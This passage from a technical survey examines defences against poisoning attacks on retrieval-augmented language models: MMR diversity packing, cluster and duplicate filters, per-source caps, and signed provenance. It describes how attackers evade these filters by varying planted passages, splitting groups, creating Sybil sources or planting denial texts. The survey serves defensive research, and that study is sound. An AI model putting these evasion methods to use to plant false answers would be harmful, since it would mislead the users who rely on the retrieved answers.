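On HotpotQA, the advantage over the default rule remained significant with two other small models, Falcon3-3B (0.029) and Phi-3.5-mini (0.048), at all four budgets from 96 to 224 tokens, and with Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters. The differences on three other question sets were not significant: −0.003 on MuSiQue, a harder multi-document set, 0.016 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.010 on CovidQA. For MuSiQue, the search had found all the evidence for only 18% of questions, so for the rest no packer could have included all of it. CovidQA questions rarely require combining documents.

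The hand-tuned rule did about as well as the submodular method. It prioritises snippets that add new question words from different documents, so it is a rough version of QueryCov and Div. Bala compared the two 14 times and found no significant difference in 12 comparisons. One comparison favoured submodular selection (the one in the table), and one, with a 14-billion-parameter model, favoured the hand-tuned rule. Bala acknowledges that a single positive result among 14 could be chance. An operator whose packer already covers the question's terms across several documents therefore has little reason to replace it with submodular selection.

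None of these experiments included an attacker, so nobody wrote the unhelpful snippets to contradict or outrank the evidence. The gains show that a packer can fit more useful evidence into a very small budget, but the experiments did not measure how often it would defeat a packing attack.

### The effect on clean accuracy

An operator would apply a diversity constraint to every question, including the great majority that no attacker has targeted. Brouillette and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy by choosing five passages from pools of about 100 and having Qwen3.8-27B, an open model released in August 2026, answer from them. On ordinary HotpotQA pools, ranking by relevance alone gave 50.8% exact matches. MMR lowered this to 50.3% with λ at 0.9, 47.6% at 0.7, 41.6% at 0.5 and 36.4% at 0.3.

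They then made near-copies of passages by shuffling their sentences and added these to the pools, keeping the pool size fixed. Half the copies came from the passages needed for the answer, so this was a deliberate stress test of crowding. The table shows the share of exact matches without copies and with the heaviest duplication.

| Selection rule | HotpotQA, no copies | HotpotQA, many copies | 2WikiMultiHopQA, no copies | 2WikiMultiHopQA, many copies |
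|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 50.8% | 41.7% | 63.4% | 49.5% |
| MMR, λ = 0.7 | 47.6% | 47.8% | 59.3% | 55.5% |
| MMR only when the top results repeat | 50.8% | 47.8% | 63.4% | 55.4% |

With many copies, MMR's accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed, while relevance ranking lost nine points. Each figure comes from a single run, but repeated tests with an older and smaller model showed the same reversal on HotpotQA. This setup is the closest benign counterpart to semantic saturation, since several versions of one passage push out another that is needed to answer the question. However, the copies were truthful and kept almost all of the original wording. Brouillette and colleagues did not test paraphrases, which an attacker could easily produce.

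MMR became worthwhile at low levels of duplication. On HotpotQA, its effect on the share of needed passages selected turned positive when between 0.12% and 0.30% of all pairs in the pool had a cosine similarity above 0.95. A pool of 100 passages contains 4,950 pairs, and five near-identical passages form ten of them, or 0.20%. An attacker who plants five near-copies for one question, a common number in poisoning experiments, could bring a clean pool into this range. The crossing point varied with the collection and the embedding model.

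Copies did much less harm to questions that need only one passage. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims that mostly have one relevant document each, MMR made no significant difference at any level of duplication. That finding is unlikely to carry over to attacks, because a copy of a genuine passage still contains the right answer, whereas every copy of A1 contains the wrong one.

Ross, van der Vegt, Koopman and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested how repetition affects the answering model. They used 1,900 questions about invented events, so that models could not answer from memory, and gave each model up to five documents that all supported the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 72.6% correctly with one document, 72.1% with five exact copies of it and 71.6% with five paraphrases. With five documents of different genres, such as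 a news story and a blog post, accuracy rose to 87.8%. Three other small models showed a similar pattern. The experiment did not test a selection rule, but it suggests that limiting copies of genuine passages loses little accuracy. A constraint that also removed independent accounts of the same fact could do more damage. Repetition may matter more when documents disagree, and Ross and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated claims swayed models between conflicting answers.

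In most other recent tests, diverse selection either did not help or made results worse. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared MMR with plain dense retrieval on 250 biomedical questions, with λ at 0.5. Contextual recall, a language model's rating of how completely the retrieved text covered the needed information, fell from 0.887 to 0.775. The rating for how directly the answers addressed the questions fell from 0.695 to 0.658, though the confidence intervals for that rating overlap. *Lost at the End* (2026) tried three values of λ on questions about images and found no improvement over ordinary ranking. *DIVERGE* (2026), which studied questions with many acceptable answers, found that simple ways of diversifying the retrieved text did not make the answers more varied. However, *Review of Inference-Time Scaling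 Strategies* (2025) describes a system in which MMR and a related method improved answer accuracy.

Brouillette and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in the candidate pools. The studies that found gains mostly used repetitive material, such as long documents split into overlapping passages, while those that found none used collections with few duplicates. Their own test supports this. On MuSiQue, with neighbouring passages sharing three-quarters of their text, MMR selected 85.0% of the needed evidence, compared with 73.2% for relevance ranking. On HotpotQA the gap was only 1.6 points. On less repetitive pools, adding MMR lowered exact matches by about three to seven points on four question sets, even after a strong reranker had sorted the passages.

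This dependence on the pool led them to the conditional rule in the last row of the table. The system first takes the most relevant passages and calculates their Vendi score, which measures how many effectively different passages they amount to. It switches to MMR only if the score is lower than the number of separate pieces of evidence the question needs. In the robot example, the default rule selects A1, A2 and part of E1, which have a Vendi score of about 1.8 with the similarities assumed earlier. The question needs two pieces of evidence, so the system would switch to MMR. If each pair of passages had a similarity of 0.50, the score would be about 2.4 and the system would keep the ordinary ranking.

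On HotpotQA, the rule switched to MMR for 92.9% of questions in the most repetitive pools but only 0.7% in clean pools, so it avoided nearly all of the loss MMR causes in clean pools. The rule requires an estimate of how many pieces of evidence a question needs. Brouillette and colleagues took that number from the benchmarks' annotations and have not tested the rule with estimates. For questions that need a single passage, the rule never turns MMR on, because the Vendi score cannot fall below 1. A worker who asked only for the robot's stopping-time limit would get the default ranking, even if every passage at the top were a copy of A1.

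## How diversity constraints fare against coordinated passages

In the robot example, MMR kept A2 out of the context because the two forged pages had an assumed similarity of 0.95. An attacker could rewrite A2 as a technician's note that mentions the same false limit in passing. Suppose the rewrite lowers the similarity between A1 and A2 to 0.50, the same as between a forged page and a genuine one, without changing A2's relevance or length. With λ still at 0.7, the second-round scores change as follows.

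| Passage | Round 2 with A1–A2 similarity of 0.95 | Round 2 with A1–A2 similarity of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| A2 (forged) | 0.345 | **0.480** |
| E1 (genuine) | **0.466** | 0.466 |
| E2 (genuine) | 0.445 | 0.445 |

A2 now comes second. The forged pages again leave too little room to fit either piece of evidence whole, so the model receives exactly what the default rule would have given it. No other value of λ above zero would help, because all three candidates now have the same penalty and differ only in relevance. The rewrite can also be imperfect, since at λ = 0.7, A2 beats E1 whenever A2's similarity to A1 is below about 0.55.

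A1 and A2 are coordinated passages: one attacker wrote both to support the same answer. The experiments described below test two kinds of defence that compare retrieved passages with one another. Duplicate filters keep one passage from each group of similar ones, and cluster filters delete the whole group. None of the experiments tests MMR, or any other diversity-based packing rule, against coordinated passages.

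In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2027) point out that coordinated passages must be relevant enough for the search to return them and close enough in meaning to support one claim. They argue that MMR reduces repetition but doesn't necessarily remove such a group. This is a fair objection to relying on MMR for a correct answer. The objection is weaker for packing attacks, where reducing the group to one or two passages may free enough space for the evidence.

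### Keeping one passage from each group

The simplest duplicate filter removes only exact copies, so an attacker can defeat it by changing one word. A near-duplicate filter compares embeddings instead. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses one as the first step of a longer defence. When two passages have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, it keeps only the higher-ranked one.

That threshold is too high for the attacks they tested. They report the average distance d between planted passages for the same question, which for vectors of length 1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − d²/2. This gives about 0.97 for POISONCRAFT, which reuses one template and varies part of the text, and about 0.93 to 0.94 for the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, in which the attacker has no access to the retriever's internals. A typical pair from either attack would therefore pass the filter.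 A lower threshold would catch more planted passages but also flag more genuine text.

*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) measured this trade-off. ("Sybil" is a security term for a set of false identities controlled by one person.) For each of 500 questions, it compared two groups of six passages supporting the same wrong answer, one made up of near-identical copies and the other of passages worded differently from one another.

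Lee and Kim's first filter measured word overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of distinct words two passages share by the number that appear in either. With a threshold of 0.60, it caught every group of copies and none of the varied groups. It missed the varied groups partly because Lee and Kim rejected groups with too much overlap when they built the benchmark, and the highest value in the full set is 0.60. A lower threshold would presumably catch more, but they don't report results for one or say how often the word filter flags genuine passages.

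For a second filter, based on an embedding model called E5, they report both kinds of result.

| Similarity threshold | Copied groups caught | Varied groups caught | Genuine same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle setting is less usable than it looks, because the last column gives the false-alarm rate per pair and a context contains many pairs. Ten genuine passages on one topic form 45 pairs, so a rate of 1.8% produces 0.8 false alarms per question on average, and 12.1% produces more than five. If the filter keeps one passage from each flagged pair, a false alarm loses little information when the two passages overlap heavily. A correct flag may also achieve little, because if only one pair in a group of six planted passages exceeded the threshold, five would remain. Lee and Kim report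 how many groups the filter flagged, not how many of the six passages it would remove.

Lee and Kim also tested whether variety makes a false answer more persuasive. They had the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 answer from a fixed mix of ten passages: six planted, two supporting the right answer and two filler.

| Response | With six copies | With six varied passages |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
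| Right answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| No answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some other answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The copies rarely produced the attacker's answer, although the model seldom gave the right one either. A word-overlap filter therefore stops the version of the attack that is less likely to succeed. Both pieces of evidence were always in the context, so the difference between the two versions reflects how well the passages persuaded the model, not whether they displaced other evidence. This result comes from one model and one fixed mixture of passages.

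With an ordinary search on the full set of 2,982 questions, about four of the six varied passages reached the top ten. Five models gave the attacker's answer in 15% to 22% of cases. Passages supporting the right answer were still in the top ten for 90.2% of questions, so most of these failures happened with some supporting evidence present. A tight token budget, which Lee and Kim did not impose, would make the attacker's passages more likely to displace that evidence.

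### Deleting the whole group

Cluster filters assume that planted passages resemble one another more than genuine ones do. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) reports an average cosine similarity on MS MARCO of 0.976 among planted passages and 0.309 among genuine ones. Jiao and colleagues examined 900 question-attack combinations, and in 862 every retrieved planted passage fell into a single cluster.

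*TrustRAG*, by Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the retrieved passages into two groups. It deletes a group whose passages are unusually close together, unless they share few word sequences. This exception protects genuine passages that happen to be grouped with a single planted one. In a second stage, the answering model generates relevant information from its training, compares it with the remaining passages and selects which ones to rely on.

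Kim and colleagues' filter, RAGDefender, estimates how many passages are planted, then deletes that many, starting with the passages that appear most often in highly similar pairs. To estimate the number for questions that need one passage, it splits the results into two clusters and finds the five most distinctive words in the results. If more than half the passages contain most of those words, the estimate is the size of the larger cluster. Otherwise, it is the size of the smaller one. For questions that need several passages, the estimate is the number of passages with above-average similarity to the rest.

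GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by distance. It sets the grouping distance separately for each question. To do so, it lists how far each passage is from its nearest neighbour, finds the largest gap in the sorted list and takes the midpoint. If that value exceeds a fixed cap, it makes no groups. Each group of three or more passages receives a suspicion score:

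cos(q, m) × log(n + 1) / s

Here q is the question's vector, m is the centre of the group, n is the number of passages in it and s is their average distance from the centre. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to s to avoid division by zero.) Large, tight groups close to the question score highest, and GuardRAG deletes only the highest-scoring group.

All three filters worked well on Natural Questions against PoisonedRAG's passages. The TrustRAG row covers the cluster filter alone, without the second stage.

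| Filter | Test | Attack success without the filter | Attack success with it | Genuine passages wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, first stage | Llama-3.1-8B, five planted passages for five places | 98% | 6% | 12–26% with no attack |
| RAGDefender | Gemini 1.5 Pro, four planted passages per genuine one | 89% | 2% | 0.54% with one planted passage per genuine one |
| GuardRAG | Llama-2-13B, five planted passages, ten retrieved | 80% | 2% | 6% under attack |

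The rows come from different models and mixtures of passages, so they can't be used to rank the filters. The figures in the last column are especially hard to compare. Kim and colleagues' pools for Natural Questions contained one passage with the answer and several others that were only loosely related. They could not include two genuine passages that agreed with each other, which is the case most likely to confuse a cluster filter. RAGDefender's method always produces two clusters for such questions, so its estimate is never zero and it deletes at least one passage even from a clean pool. Kim and colleagues found that it still kept the passage with the answer 97% of the time when there was no attack.

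Zhou and colleagues tested the defense on clean pools, using three question sets and three embedding models. The cluster filter removed 12% to 33% of genuine passages, and about half with the wording check turned off. GPT-4o's accuracy on clean HotpotQA questions fell from 82% to 76% with the filter alone. Adding the second stage raised it to 84%, but that stage depends on what the model learned in training. GPT-4o answered 76% of the Natural Questions correctly without any passages, the same share as with ordinary retrieval. A model that was not trained on the robot's manual would have little knowledge to compare the passages with.

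Cluster filters also depend on the attacker planting several similar passages. When Zhou and colleagues planted only one passage per question on Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave the attacker's answer in 73% of cases without a defence and 50% with the cluster filter. GuardRAG never removes a group of fewer than three, so it would keep two forged pages such as A1 and A2 in the context even if they had the same meaning.

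Jiao and colleagues separated the effect of retrieving more passages from the effect of deleting a suspicious group of them. With three planted passages per question on HotpotQA and Llama-2-13B as the answering model, attack success was 76% with five retrieved passages and 74% with ten. Deleting the suspicious group from five passages reduced attack success to 8%, with 60% of answers correct. The full system, which starts from ten passages, reduced it to 3%, with 86% correct. Retrieving more passages barely reduced attack success by itself, but it gave the system other evidence to use after the deletion.

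GuardRAG took an average of 7.7 seconds per question on two consumer graphics cards. Two defences that query the model about passages separately or compare the passages' claims took 11 to 12 seconds, and one that only changes the prompt took 1.6 seconds. Jiao and colleagues give no time for an undefended system, so it is unclear how much delay the filter adds. The filter makes no extra calls to the language model. Because it deletes text, GuardRAG used about 408 tokens per question, compared with 1,466 to 1,979 for the other three defences.

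### Attacks that spread the passages out

All three teams tested attackers who know that similarity among planted passages can expose them. Kim and colleagues planted two passages per genuine one on MS MARCO and minimised the similarity among them. The attack succeeded 15% of the time with RAGDefender and 97% without it. Attack success was 8% when the attacker paraphrased the passages and 12% when the attacker swapped in synonyms. Kim and colleagues suggest that planted passages must keep certain key terms to convey the attacker's message, and that these terms still link the passages to one another.

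In the first of two attacks on GuardRAG, Jiao and colleagues split five planted passages into a group of three and a group of two, with different content in each. GuardRAG removed 99% of the planted passages even though it deletes only one group per question, so the two groups must usually have merged into one. Attack success fell to 6%, from 76% without a defence.

The second attacker could observe the defence's output and used it to choose the five least conspicuous passages from 15 candidates. GuardRAG removed 72% of the planted passages, and only 64% of answers were correct. The attack succeeded 23% of the time, almost four times as often as the simpler attack, compared with 77% without a defence.

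TrustRAG did worse when outside researchers tested it. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that spreads support for the false answer across passages that differ in style, give different reasons for believing it and share little wording. Another passage casts doubt on the basis for the true answer. The researchers planted five passages per question and retrieved five, using 100 questions from each set and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the attack's average success rates against the complete TrustRAG system, including its second stage. A white-box attacker can also use the retriever's internal calculations.

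| Question set and attacker's access | PoisonedRAG against TrustRAG | Divide and Doubt against TrustRAG | Divide and Doubt with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, black-box | 2.33% | 29.00% | 90.67% |
| HotpotQA, white-box | 2.33% | 36.33% | 91.00% |
| Natural Questions, black-box | 4.00% | 18.33% | 87.67% |
| Natural Questions, white-box | 3.33% | 26.67% | 93.33% |

TrustRAG still stopped most of the attacks, but the attackers wrote their passages without any feedback from the defence. An attacker who could test passages against TrustRAG would probably do better.

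In a separate test with Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues also measured how many of the retrieved planted passages got through the cluster filter. The share was 90.5% with their limits on shared wording and 42.9% without them. When there was no defence, the attack's success rate was between 93% and 95% either way, so the variety helped the passages evade the filter without making them less convincing.

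This conflicts with what Zhou and colleagues concluded from their own test of varied passages. They describe TrustRAG as robust to such attacks, reporting an attack success rate of 8% on Natural Questions with Mistral-Nemo-12B answering and five planted passages per question. The detailed results in their appendix support a weaker claim. On Natural Questions, the varied passages made up only 29% of the retrieved text before filtering, so the search had already excluded most of them. On HotpotQA, where they made up 88%, the cluster filter reduced their share only to 50%, and attack success was 18%. By comparison, the filter reduced the share of PoisonedRAG's original passages from 99% to 1%.

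Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that varied passages can get past the cluster filter, but say that the second stage stops them. They also argue that only passages that closely resemble one another mislead the model, and that the filter catches those. Neither of the later studies supports this argument. Chen and colleagues' varied passages were as effective as less varied ones when there was no defence, and Lee and Kim's varied passages were several times as likely as copies to produce the attacker's answer.

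The same experiments cast doubt on RAGDefender, but for a different reason. On HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG succeeded 87% to 96% of the time against it, about as often as with no defence. Kim and colleagues assume that the search returns at least one genuine passage, but the five planted passages often filled all five places. That explanation is weaker for Natural Questions, where the search returned fewer of Chen and colleagues' planted passages. The attack still succeeded 78% to 89% of the time, and the two teams' results remain hard to reconcile.

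### Telling coordination from honest agreement

The weakness of all these rules can be set out as an argument with three premises.

1. The rule compares passages by their wording or embeddings, which do not record who wrote them or whether they are true.
2. Genuine passages that answer the same question often resemble one another.
3. An attacker can make false passages differ from one another while they support the same answer.

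It follows that a rule against similarity can discard corroboration and favour varied falsehoods.

The first premise is true by design. The clearest evidence for the second comes from Jiao and colleagues' tests with no attacker. With GuardRAG in place, 90% of answers were correct on ordinary clean pools. Adding near-identical copies of correct passages left accuracy at 90%, because the near-duplicate step removed most of the copies and kept one of each. Adding paraphrases of correct passages lowered accuracy to 72%. None was similar enough for the near-duplicate step to remove, so they formed tight groups that the cluster step deleted. In total, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the genuine passages.

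One of their case studies shows the same error during an attack. The question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Of the ten passages, five planted ones gave Montgomery County, four genuine ones gave Lehigh County, which is correct, and one was an apartment listing. The nine passages that named a county were close together, so GuardRAG put them in one group and deleted it. The model answered "Lehigh County" with only the apartment listing in its context, presumably from memory. This counts as a perfect defence by attack success and accuracy, even though the evidence survival rate was zero.

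Divide and Doubt supports the third premise. The passages its attack generated for HotpotQA without access to the retriever had an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.90 for PoisonedRAG's.

The robot example shows how the conclusion can follow even when the evidence ranks first. If the relevance scores are swapped so that E1 has 0.92, E2 0.90, A1 0.88 and A2 0.85, the default rule includes both pieces of evidence whole. E1 and E2 still have a similarity of 0.60, and every other pair, including the two forged pages, has 0.50. With λ at 0.5, MMR selects E1, then A1, then A2, and the space runs out before E2. The genuine share of the context falls from 38% to 20%. E2 is left out because it is more similar to E1 than either forgery is to any other passage. At these similarities, this happens whenever λ is below two-thirds.

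One reply is that when similar passages are genuine, keeping only one from each group removes only repetition, which added little accuracy in Ross and colleagues' tests. The contrast between GuardRAG's results on copies and paraphrases also supports this. The reply is strongest for questions with one short answer, which any surviving genuine passage can supply, and weaker when the model has to choose between conflicting claims. For example, if the rule cuts five genuine accounts to one but keeps three varied forgeries, the model receives three false passages and only one genuine one.

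Keeping one passage from a group of similar passages also guarantees that some of the attack survives whenever the group is false. CoordGuard, the defence that Li and colleagues propose, normally deletes the whole group if its passages are both relevant to the question and similar to each other. They also tested a version that keeps the group's most central passage. It restored some coverage on clean questions, but it did so by retaining material from planted groups, so they did not adopt it as a main setting.

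Another reply is that attackers can vary planted passages only so much. The passages have to stay on topic and support the same answer, so some resemblance should remain. The adaptive tests of RAGDefender and GuardRAG partly support this, since both filters still blocked most attacks. CoordGuard's results do too. Li and colleagues planted three passages per question, retrieved five and counted only questions where at least one planted passage reached the model. Deleting the suspicious group reduced attack success from 57.6% to 16.7%. Deleting the same number of passages at random reduced it only to 48%, so the grouping did carry information about the attack.

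Genuine passages can produce much the same signal as coordinated ones. Li and colleagues tested how well CoordGuard's score separates attacked questions from clean ones. In pairs of one attacked and one clean question, the attacked question scored higher 66% to 74% of the time, depending on the embedding model, compared with 50% by chance. When CoordGuard deleted a group of passages whenever it found one, it intervened on about 90% of clean questions, and clean accuracy fell from 32.8% to 19.2%, a loss of about four in ten correct answers.

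A more cautious version acts only when the score is unusually high compared with a sample of clean questions. This kept clean accuracy at 31.5%, but attack success was 33.1%, about twice the rate of the stricter version. Brouillette and colleagues' conditional rule for MMR is a similar compromise, intervening only when the top results are repetitive. Such calibration limits the accuracy a similarity rule loses on clean questions, but the score remains ambiguous because passages supporting a well-documented fact can score the same as coordinated forged passages.

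The most promising response is to use information from outside the text. Four genuine passages about Macungie corroborate each other if different people wrote them independently, but the five forged ones do not, because one attacker wrote them all. Similarity measures cannot establish whether passages were written independently, but a record of where each document came from sometimes can, provided that the attacker cannot easily create new origins.

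## Source balancing and what it can guarantee

Source balancing limits how many passages or tokens each source may contribute, regardless of their wording. If the attacker rewrites A2 as a technician's note, MMR no longer penalises it for repeating A1, but a limit of one passage per source still excludes it, provided the system has recorded the same source for both pages. The same would be true of the varied passages in Lee and Kim's benchmark.

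An attacker can try to evade a per-source limit by creating Sybil sources, which look independent but all belong to the attacker. The limit only helps to the extent that such sources are hard to create.

### What counts as a source

An operator can apply the limit to documents, authors, websites or owners. Limiting by document is easiest, because the system records which file each passage came from. It also gives the weakest protection, since an attacker who uploads A1 and A2 as two files gets two allowances. Grouping by author or website catches more, but the author's name is often text that the uploader typed. The owner, meaning the person or organisation that controls the material, matters most for security and is the hardest to establish.

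Web search engines had this problem long before RAG. Matt Cutts, a Google engineer at the time, recalls in *Google 2000 vs. Google 2011* that search engines in 1999 and early 2000 often returned 50 results from a single domain. In February 2000 Google began showing at most two results per hostname, the full name of a server, such as news.example.com. Within months, people were creating extra subdomains to get around the limit. Cutts had saved the results of more than 40,000 searches from October 2000. For "buy domain name", seven of the top ten results came from domain-searcher.com, spread over four hostnames with at most two results each, so they complied with Google's limit.

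Google now generally shows no more than two listings per site among its top results. According to Google's guide to its ranking systems, subdomains usually count as part of the main domain, but Google treats them as separate sites when that seems relevant. It needs an exception like this because, as Mozilla notes, some domain owners hand out subdomains to parties who do not trust one another. jefftk's *History of the Public Suffix List* includes the blogging domain blogspot.com as an example. If Google treated blogspot.com as one source, thousands of unrelated bloggers would have to share two listings.

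No algorithm can determine from a domain name alone which part its owner registered, so browsers rely on a maintained list, the Public Suffix List. A packer could use it to count each blog on blogspot.com as a separate source and all the pages of an ordinary company site as one. However, the list doesn't show whether one person registered five domains. Sources are easier to identify in a private collection. A factory, for example, knows which supplier sent each manual and can require staff to log in before uploading documents.

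### Ways to divide the space

In the robot example, assume that A1 and A2 share a source and that E1 and E2 each have their own. A cap of one passage per source admits A1, E1 and E2. This keeps all the evidence, but A1 is long and takes up 450 of the 830 tokens used, or 54%. With a cap of 250 tokens per source instead, the packer cuts A1 to 250 tokens and leaves out A2, which lowers the forged share to 40% (250 of 630). However, this leaves 370 tokens of the budget unused, and the cap would shorten a long genuine passage in the same way.

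A quota instead reserves space for a particular kind of source. Suppose the operator sets aside 400 tokens for manuals obtained directly from the manufacturer, and E1 and E2 both come from such manuals. Together they need 380 tokens, so they fit no matter how many forged pages compete for the other 600.

Taking turns means choosing the best passage from each source, then the second best from each, until the budget runs out. This fills all the available space, but here the last 170 tokens go to A2.

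Packers can also apply diminishing rewards, lowering the score of each additional passage from a source. Search Engine Roundtable's *Clarification on Sub Domains in Google* described a similar "damping factor" that Google planned in 2007, which would make it harder for a third result from one domain to rank, and harder still for a fourth. If the packer multiplies the relevance of a source's second passage by 0.9, A2 falls from 0.90 to 0.81, behind both pieces of evidence. With a factor of 0.98, it scores 0.882 and still ranks ahead of E1. Diminishing rewards therefore set no firm limit on how many passages can come from a source with high enough scores.

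The table compares these rules when the forged pages share a source and when the attacker has given each its own.

| Rule | Forged share, one source | Forged share, two sources | Evidence tokens kept with two forged sources (of 380) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 85% | 85% | 150 |
| One passage per source | 54% | 85% | 150 |
| 250 tokens per source | 40% | 57% | 380 |
| 400 tokens reserved for the manufacturer | 61% | 61% | 380 |
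| Taking turns | 62% | 85% | 150 |
| Second passage multiplied by 0.9 | 62% | 85% | 150 |

An attacker can defeat the passage cap, turn-taking and diminishing rewards by adding one source name. The token cap still works because two sources limited to 250 tokens each leave 500 for everyone else. The quota also works because the forged pages cannot enter the reserved space, but the operator has to be sure which documents really came from the manufacturer.

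### The bound

Suppose the context has k slots for passages, each source may fill at most c of them, and the attacker controls m sources. Those sources can supply at most mc passages between them, and there are only k slots, so the attacker gets at most

min(k, mc)

With ten slots and a limit of two passages per source, an attacker with two sources can take four slots, and one with five can take all ten. In Cutts's example from 2000, four hostnames held seven of the ten places, out of a possible eight.

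At least k − mc slots remain for other sources, if the pool has enough passages to fill them. When the packer works down the ranking, evidence is certain to be included if it is among the first k − mc passages left after removing the attacker's passages and any genuine passages that exceed their own source's cap. With two attacker sources in the ten-slot example, it must be among the first six. The bound does not ensure that those six passages are useful, and irrelevant pages can fill the slots.

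With a cap of t tokens per source and a budget of B tokens, an attacker who controls m sources gets at most min(B, mt) tokens. The robot evidence needs 380 of the 1,000 tokens, which leaves 620. A cap of 250 therefore protects the evidence against two forged sources but not three. If three forged sources outranked the evidence, they would take 750 tokens, and E2 would shrink from 180 tokens to 50.

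When sources take turns filling slots, the attacker's share depends on how many genuine sources are in the pool. If the attacker controls two of five sources and each has enough passages, the attacker gets four of ten slots. If there is only one genuine source alongside the attacker's two, the attacker gets six or seven. A cap of two passages per source would hold the attacker to four slots in both cases, but with one genuine source it would leave four slots empty.

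All of this assumes that the source labels are true. False labels can evade the cap, and they can also cause the packer to drop another passage. If A1 carried the label of E1's source, it would take that source's only place and the packer would drop E1 entirely, whereas the default rule keeps three-quarters of it. An operator who cannot verify labels could therefore be worse off with a cap than without one.

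The bound also doesn't limit m, which depends on how easily an attacker can add sources. Another file or subdomain is almost free. Another domain requires a registration fee, and another verified supplier account in a company's document system may require a break-in. Filling the context takes k/c sources, rounded up, so lowering c means the attacker needs more of them. But the system then needs just as many genuine sources to fill the context when there is no attack.

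### A small share can decide the answer

The bound limits how much of the context an attacker occupies. It does not limit the effect of that text on the answer.

*InceptionRAG* achieved its high success rates with only two planted passages among ten. One passage links the false answer to a related subject, and the other claims that this subject and the one in the question have the same answer. Neither states the false answer to the question, so the model draws that conclusion itself. A cap of one passage per source would admit only one of the two if both came from the same source. If they came from different sources, both would get in, and the attacker would hold just 20% of the slots.

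Part of the effect came from added phrases, tuned against the target system, that made the documents look authoritative. Without them, the attack's success rate with Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 83–90% to 40–66%, depending on the question set. On Natural Questions, the full attack succeeded 88% of the time with Gemini but only 46% with the much weaker Llama-2-7B, which often failed to connect the two documents.

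A single document can be enough to make a model give a wrong answer. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, planted one text of up to 100 words in a context of five passages. The text names the correct answer and explains why readers should reject it. Across eight models and three question sets, the attack's success rate ranged from 31% to 94%. Removing the denial, so that the text merely asserted the wrong answer, lowered the average success rate by 17 points. GPT-5.5 was among the most resistant models, at 31% to 44%, but another one-document attack, which presents the correct answer as out of date, succeeded against it 69% to 91% of the time. These rates may be somewhat high, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted every response that contained the wrong answer, even if the response rejected it.

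*ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a planted document that cites a set of supposedly independent authorities. A per-source cap cannot keep this document out, because it has to allow each source at least one passage. The cap also counts documents by where they came from, so this one counts as a single source, even though a model may treat it as several independent sources that agree.

Honest sources can also multiply a claim. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) analyses systems in which one source returns as several reports after software has summarised, translated or critiqued it. The paper defines an epistemic Sybil as a report that appears to be another source but adds no evidence. If three trade websites republished the attacker's false stopping-time limit in good faith, a cap would give each of them a full allowance. The bound would then hold only if m included every source that repeats the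 attacker's claim, whether or not the attacker controls it.

### Weighting and verifying sources

A cap applies equally to a peer-reviewed article and an anonymous post. Reliability weighting instead favours sources that the operator trusts. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiply each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.30 for AI-generated text. They tested the method with ten questions and 120 health documents. Ten of the documents contained false claims and carried low-trust labels.

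The share of false documents in the top five results fell from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 places to 14 across ten questions. Results improved on four questions, stayed the same on four and got worse on two. The effect is surprisingly small for such unequal weights. A user-generated post with a weight of 0.40 and a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.36, so a peer-reviewed article would tie with it at a similarity of only 0.38. Perhaps the 15 candidates per question often included too few trusted documents to replace the false ones. Precision, the share of the top five that was on topic, rose more clearly, from 0.48 to 0.72, although ten questions are too few to support firm conclusions.

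Weighting doesn't guarantee any source a minimum amount of space. It depends on correct labels and sensible weights, and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose theirs by hand. They acknowledge that an attacker who obtained a high-trust label would avoid the penalty. A cap would still limit that attacker to c passages per high-trust label, while weighting would promote all of the attacker's passages.

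Signed provenance aims to make the labels themselves trustworthy. In Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, each document arrives with a digital signature covering its content, source and date, and the system rejects documents with missing or invalid signatures before they enter the collection. Patil also derives a bound. If a fraction p of the documents have valid signatures and the attacker cannot forge one, then

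attack success ≤ (1 − p) × success without the defence

The proof does not justify that multiplication. If the system rejects every new unsigned document, an outside attacker cannot succeed, whatever the value of p. If it still accepts some, a single planted document may change the answer to its target question, even when 99% of the collection is signed. The case p = 1 is sound, and it is the useful one, because outsiders cannot add anything when every document must have a valid signature.

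Insiders can pass signature checks because they have valid signatures. Patil tested 200 questions on 500 passages. With signature checks alone, insider attacks succeeded 8% to 11% of the time, the same as with no defence. The full system also compares new documents with trusted ones already in the collection. Under the full system, insiders who added documents never succeeded, but those who altered existing documents succeeded 17.5% of the time. The comparison also relies on the starting collection being clean. The success rate was still zero when 2% of that collection was already poisoned, but it reached 5.7% when 5% was.

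The undefended attacks in this test were weak, at 8% to 13%, so the test doesn't show how well the content checks would handle an attack like DenialRAG. The signatures were also simulated. The estimated overhead is small, about 6 milliseconds per document and 10 per question. For source balancing, the main benefit of signatures would be that outsiders could not inflate the count of sources.

### Reading passages separately

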